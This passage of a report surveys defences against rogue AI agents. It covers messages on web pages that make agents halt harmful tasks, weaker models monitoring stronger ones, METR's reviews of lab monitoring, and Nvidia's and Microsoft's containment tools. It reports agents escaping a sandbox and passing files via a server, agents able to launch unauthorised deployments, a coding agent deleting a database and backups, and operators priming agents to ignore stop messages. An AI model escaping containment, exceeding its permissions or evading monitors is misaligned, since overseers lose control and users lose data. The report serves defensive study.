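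halt rate = K / (1 − R)

K is the share of all runs in which the agent stopped as soon as it read the message, and R is the share in which it had already refused the task. If an agent refuses 50 of 100 tasks by itself and stops at the message in 40 of the other 50, the halt rate is 80 percent.

A hand-written command to stop halted agents 46 percent of the time on average, compared with 23 percent for a legal notice citing American, British and EU laws and 4 percent for a string of characters optimised by computer to trigger refusals. The most effective message, at 47 percent, came from AutoGuard, a system in which one AI model proposes messages and another judges whether they stopped an agent. An algorithm then picks whichever of 100 candidates works on the widest range of agents and tasks. AutoGuard looks for messages that lead the agent to conclude that its task is illegitimate, instead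 of ordering it to stop.

Results differed widely between models. GPT-5.2 abandoned 62 percent of the harmful tasks without any message, so it would have stopped in some of the runs anyway. Grok 4.3 shows the effect of the messages more clearly, because it finished 93 percent of the tasks without one. In its ordinary configuration, Grok stopped in 89 percent of the runs in which it read the hand-written command and 74 percent of those in which it read AutoGuard's message. Gemma 4 stopped in only 9 percent, averaged over all the messages.

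The legal notice comes closest to a deterrent. It stopped the ordinary GPT-5.2 agent 73 percent of the time, but it worked only 0.16 percent of the time on a version of the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 altered to stop refusing harmful requests, which is the kind of model a criminal would prefer. AutoGuard still stopped the altered model in 39 percent of runs. This is probably the most encouraging result in the study, because the altered model never refused a task by itself. AutoGuard did much worse when the operator had prepared the agent for such messages. On Grok 4.3, the share of all runs it stopped fell from 71 to 31 percent.

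Lee and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 agents 250 harmless tasks on pages with the same messages.

| Message on the page | Harmful runs stopped at once | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 79% |
| Hand-written command | 53% | 1% |
| Legal notice | 32% | 2% |
| Optimised string | 6% | 48% |
| AutoGuard | 50% | 22% |

Suppose 1,000 agents visit a shop and 20 are malicious. At these rates, AutoGuard would stop about ten malicious agents and ruin about 555 harmless tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the message only where most of the harm happens, such as on payment pages and bulk downloads. An agent comparing prices would then avoid the message, but an agent paying a bill for its owner would still encounter it.

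The study ran each combination of agent, task and message only once, and it did not check whether a task that continued to the end did any damage. It also guaranteed that the agent would see the message. On a real site, an agent might never open the page with the message, so the halt rates are upper limits on what a site could expect.

### Repairing flaws before bots use them

Repairing a software flaw stops every bot that relies on that flaw, regardless of who sent the bot or what it has been told to ignore. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, to test how much of this work AI could do alone. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software, with no human help once the final had started. The organisers had planted the flaws in advance.

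The systems combined language models with older techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. A crash proves that a flaw exists. A repair counted only if it stopped the crash and the program still did its job, so a computer could check most of the work. Few other jobs in AI policing are as easy to check. For example, no test can prove that an agent's intentions were innocent.

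Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. Published totals for the planted flaws differ, so the systems found either 86 percent (of 63) or 77 percent (of 70), compared with 37 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced repairs for 11 of them. Each task cost about $152 on average. The winners, Team Atlanta, received $4 million.

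Later models have found far more real flaws than the 18 found in the DARPA final. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed it in November 2026 and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4 percent of the total were marked as fixed.

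The 4 percent figure probably underestimates repairs, because maintainers may fix a flaw without telling Anthropic and some of the reports must have been recent. VulnCheck also sells information about software flaws and wrote its review as a critic. Even so, the gap is so wide that delayed paperwork probably doesn't explain all of it.

In the DARPA final, a repair was finished when it passed the tests. In ordinary software, a maintainer has to understand the report, decide whether the repair is safe and publish a new version, which users then have to install. If each of the 4,866 reports took four hours, the maintainers' part would take ten people about a year. A large company could pay ten people to do that, but the work falls on many separate projects, some run by volunteers. If a company sends them reports faster than they can read them, the bottleneck moves to the maintainers' review.

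Maintainers have limited time to fix flaws because attackers' models improve too. Microsoft estimates that open-weight models are about seven months behind closed ones at orchestrating attacks. If the same lag applies to finding flaws, a maintainer who receives a report from a leading model has roughly seven months to act before attackers using open-weight models can find the same flaw. A state with a strong model of its own may already be able to find it.

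Repairs also don't stop bots from using stolen credentials, which OpenAI's agents used to get into Hugging Face. A company could install every update on the day it appears and still lose its data to a bot with an employee's password.

### When the watcher is weaker

An AI monitor may have to watch an agent that is more capable than itself, either because the stronger model is new and nobody trusts it yet or because a weaker monitor is cheaper. Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They treated oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent, and scored both with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the guard's rating minus the opponent's is D, the guard should win with probability

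P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With equal ratings the guard wins half the time. If the guard is 400 points weaker, it wins about one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues found that a model's skill as a guard stays flat while the model is too weak to understand the game, then rises roughly in a straight line with its general ability, and flattens again once it has mastered the game. The slope of the rise depends on the game. Where guarding skill rises faster with ability than the opponent's skill does, making both models more capable helps the guard.

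"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" uses the fitted curves to estimate how often a chain of overseers, similar to the one Stuart Armstrong suggested, would succeed. With a gap of 400 points between the first trusted model and the strongest one, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 percent in a debate game, 13.5 percent in Mafia, a party game about hidden identities, 10.0 percent when the guard had to find a backdoor in computer code, and 9.4 percent in a war game. Larger gaps lowered the chances.

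Finding the backdoor is the most relevant of these to malicious bots, and a one in ten chance of success is poor. But the numbers come from short games between models that are now old, and the guard gives only one verdict per game. A company that owns the machines can give its monitor the agent's full record and many more chances.

Two later studies support the idea that a monitor can partly compensate for being weaker than the agent it watches. Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, found that how a monitor works through a long record mattered more than what it had been told about the agent. With a better way of dividing up the record, weaker models could reliably monitor stronger agents. But monitors became much less reliable when the agents knew about them. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that a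 weak monitor caught more when it had more computing time, and that the extra time helped more when the monitor could also read the agent's written reasoning.

Kale and colleagues also found that sending human reviewers only the cases the monitor had already flagged raised the share of misbehaviour caught by about 15 percent, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. In a search as large as Anthropic's, that rate would produce about 4.8 million false flags.

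Nobody has established how monitoring scales for agents doing long tasks on real systems. METR, the outside evaluator that reviewed some of the 2026 break-ins, listed finding this out as one of its aims in its *November 2025 progress report*.

### Monitoring inside the AI companies

METR has since looked at how AI developers monitor their own agents. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of the risks from agents that the companies use themselves. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a machine-made summary of the assessment, monitors caught more than 80 percent of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. The summary also gives METR's main finding, that agents in those months plausibly had "the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without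 the company's permission. The summary is dated May 19, and by the end of that month some of OpenAI's agents had reached the internet from a training environment.

METR's judgement in October was less reassuring about the monitors. METR reviewed the section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August risk report, where Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

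METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to suspect that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can't tell whether the monitors missed misbehaviour in the records they read or never received the agents' records, in which case even a monitor that recognises 80 percent of the misbehaviour it reads would be no use. The public report includes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, according to the contents list of thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

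This finding is more worrying than a low catch rate would be, because if the models' limited ability keeps the risk low, the risk will rise with each stronger model unless the monitors also improve. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

Outside reviewers depend on what a company lets them see. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (March 2026) also drew on nonpublic evidence that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving a critic material that made its monitoring look worse. Most companies that run AI agents have had no comparable review.

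### Nvidia's hardware watchdog

Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on September 28, 2026. One part, OpenShell, is free software that runs each agent in a sandbox. A supervisor program checks every request the agent sends out of the sandbox against the owner's policy, while the operating system limits which files and processes the agent can touch (Mascellino, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*). According to Nvidia's product page, an agent starts with no access and receives only the permissions its task needs. People can approve or reject requests for more, and Salesforce has built this approval step into the office chat program Slack.

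The other part, Sentry, is optional and runs on a separate Nvidia processor that handles a server's network traffic. In Nvidia's largest systems, this processor sits on the only path between the agent and its model, so it can cut the agent off even if the agent has taken control of the main computer. Nvidia promises that this takes milliseconds. NVIDIA (2026) compares the design to web browsers, which became safer by isolating each page from the rest of the computer instead of trusting every web developer.

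Much of this isn't AI policing in the usual sense. OpenShell applies fixed rules that nothing a model writes can change, which Nvidia presents as an advantage. An agent can't argue its way past a fixed rule or collude with it, but the rule also can't detect harm that the policy's writer didn't foresee.

Anthropic and Microsoft were among the organisations working with the platform at its launch, which shows interest but is little evidence of how well it works. Nvidia executive Justin Boitano told reporters that the platform could have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face if developers had used it in early tests, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026). By then, Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face. Nvidia has also resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that technical guardrails can keep agents under control, as Bomey (2026) reports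 in *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"*.

The claim is plausible but far from certain. OpenAI's agents were already in a sandbox, and they got out through a software server that an OpenShell policy would probably also have had to allow. A strict policy might have prevented the message board by letting agents download from the server but not leave files there for one another, though somebody would have had to think of that rule beforehand.

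Speed alone would not have helped, because OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the June 27 alert. Speed matters more in a case TechSpot mentions, where a coding agent deleted a start-up's main database and its backups in nine seconds. No person could have read an alert in time, but a rule against deleting backups would have saved them.

In *What OpenShell Gets Right, What NemoClaw Still Can't Fix*, the security company Trend Micro, which competes for the same customers, praises the isolation but points out that OpenShell only controls what an agent can do on its host machine. It doesn't inspect what agents tell each other through the tools that connect them, so an agent that an attacker has taken over could mislead every agent that relies on it. Trend Micro criticized the design of OpenShell alone and did not measure how often this happens.

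### Microsoft's Guardian Agents

Microsoft's controls, announced on October 19, come closer to AI that polices AI. *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes software that first looks for agents on employees' computers and can recognise 60 kinds, including Claude Code and Codex. The software then gives each agent an identity and a risk score, which rises when the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or employer intended.

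The score determines what the agent is allowed to do. As the score rises, the agent may first be limited to reading. Riskier actions can require a person's approval, and at the highest scores the software isolates the agent or shuts it down. Permissions expire when the task ends, and an agent can never have more authority than the person it works for.

A change in the score also triggers the Guardian Agents, which are AI agents that investigate the suspect system and either recommend containing it or contain it themselves. People still write the policy and the approval rules. The Guardian Agents can watch, block and quarantine, but only on the customer's own systems.

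They belong to Project Perception, a wider security system that also covers repairs. Forrester's *Microsoft's Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* describes teams of agents that look for ways into a company, rank those openings and then build defences. Microsoft sells the new controls through Project Perception and a business subscription called Microsoft 365 E7, according to Abdo (2026) in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*.

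The gradual response limits the harm from a mistake, but it still depends on the risk score. A customer would need to know how often the score rises for a harmless agent and stays low for a harmful one.

A customer's security staff could measure this without waiting for Microsoft. They could run harmless test agents that deliberately break a rule, without telling the monitor's operators when, and record how many the system catches and how long it takes. Over the same weeks, they could count the ordinary agents it interrupts. If several companies published such results for both products, buyers could compare the products, which they can't do from a list of well-known partners.

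### From tests to real attacks

Real attackers adapt to defences, unlike the planted flaws in DARPA's contest. KILLBENCH gives a rough idea of how much this can weaken a defence. A single change in how the operator set up the agent removed more than half of AutoGuard's effect on Grok 4.3. The operator had not tried different changes to find the most effective one, as a criminal with a month to spare would. Attackers could do the same with any monitor they can buy and test their agents against privately.

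Tests also contain far more misbehaviour than ordinary use does. In KILLBENCH, 69 percent of the 800 tasks were harmful. At the much lower rates found in ordinary use, a monitor that caught the same share of misbehaviour would raise mostly false alarms, and staff who have seen hundreds of those may dismiss a real alarm.

Some tests make attackers look stronger than they are. Microsoft reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company without human help, but the company had no defenders. A real company might have noticed one of the steps. But real attacks are catching up with those in tests. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described JADEPUFFER, which Microsoft calls the first documented case of automated ransomware extortion.

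The hardest limit to overcome is that a monitor sees only the machines whose owners have installed it. Suppose companies that run half of all agents install a monitor, the monitor recognises 80 percent of the serious misbehaviour it sees, and someone acts in time on three-quarters of its alerts. Then

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 30%

so seven in ten serious cases still go ahead. A perfect monitor would raise the figure only to 37.5 percent, while installing the existing one everywhere would raise it to 60 percent. Spreading an ordinary monitor widely can therefore do more good than improving it. It may also be slow, since Bomey and Sabin report that some security teams already feel overwhelmed by new threats and by the choice of products.

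When a criminal runs an agent on their own computer, the first number in that product is zero, because neither Nvidia's watchdog nor a Guardian Agent will ever run there. The victim can still monitor its own network. The Hugging Face model that picked the intrusion out of a stream of alerts did so without any control over the attacking agents, and it remains the clearest field success for an AI detector.
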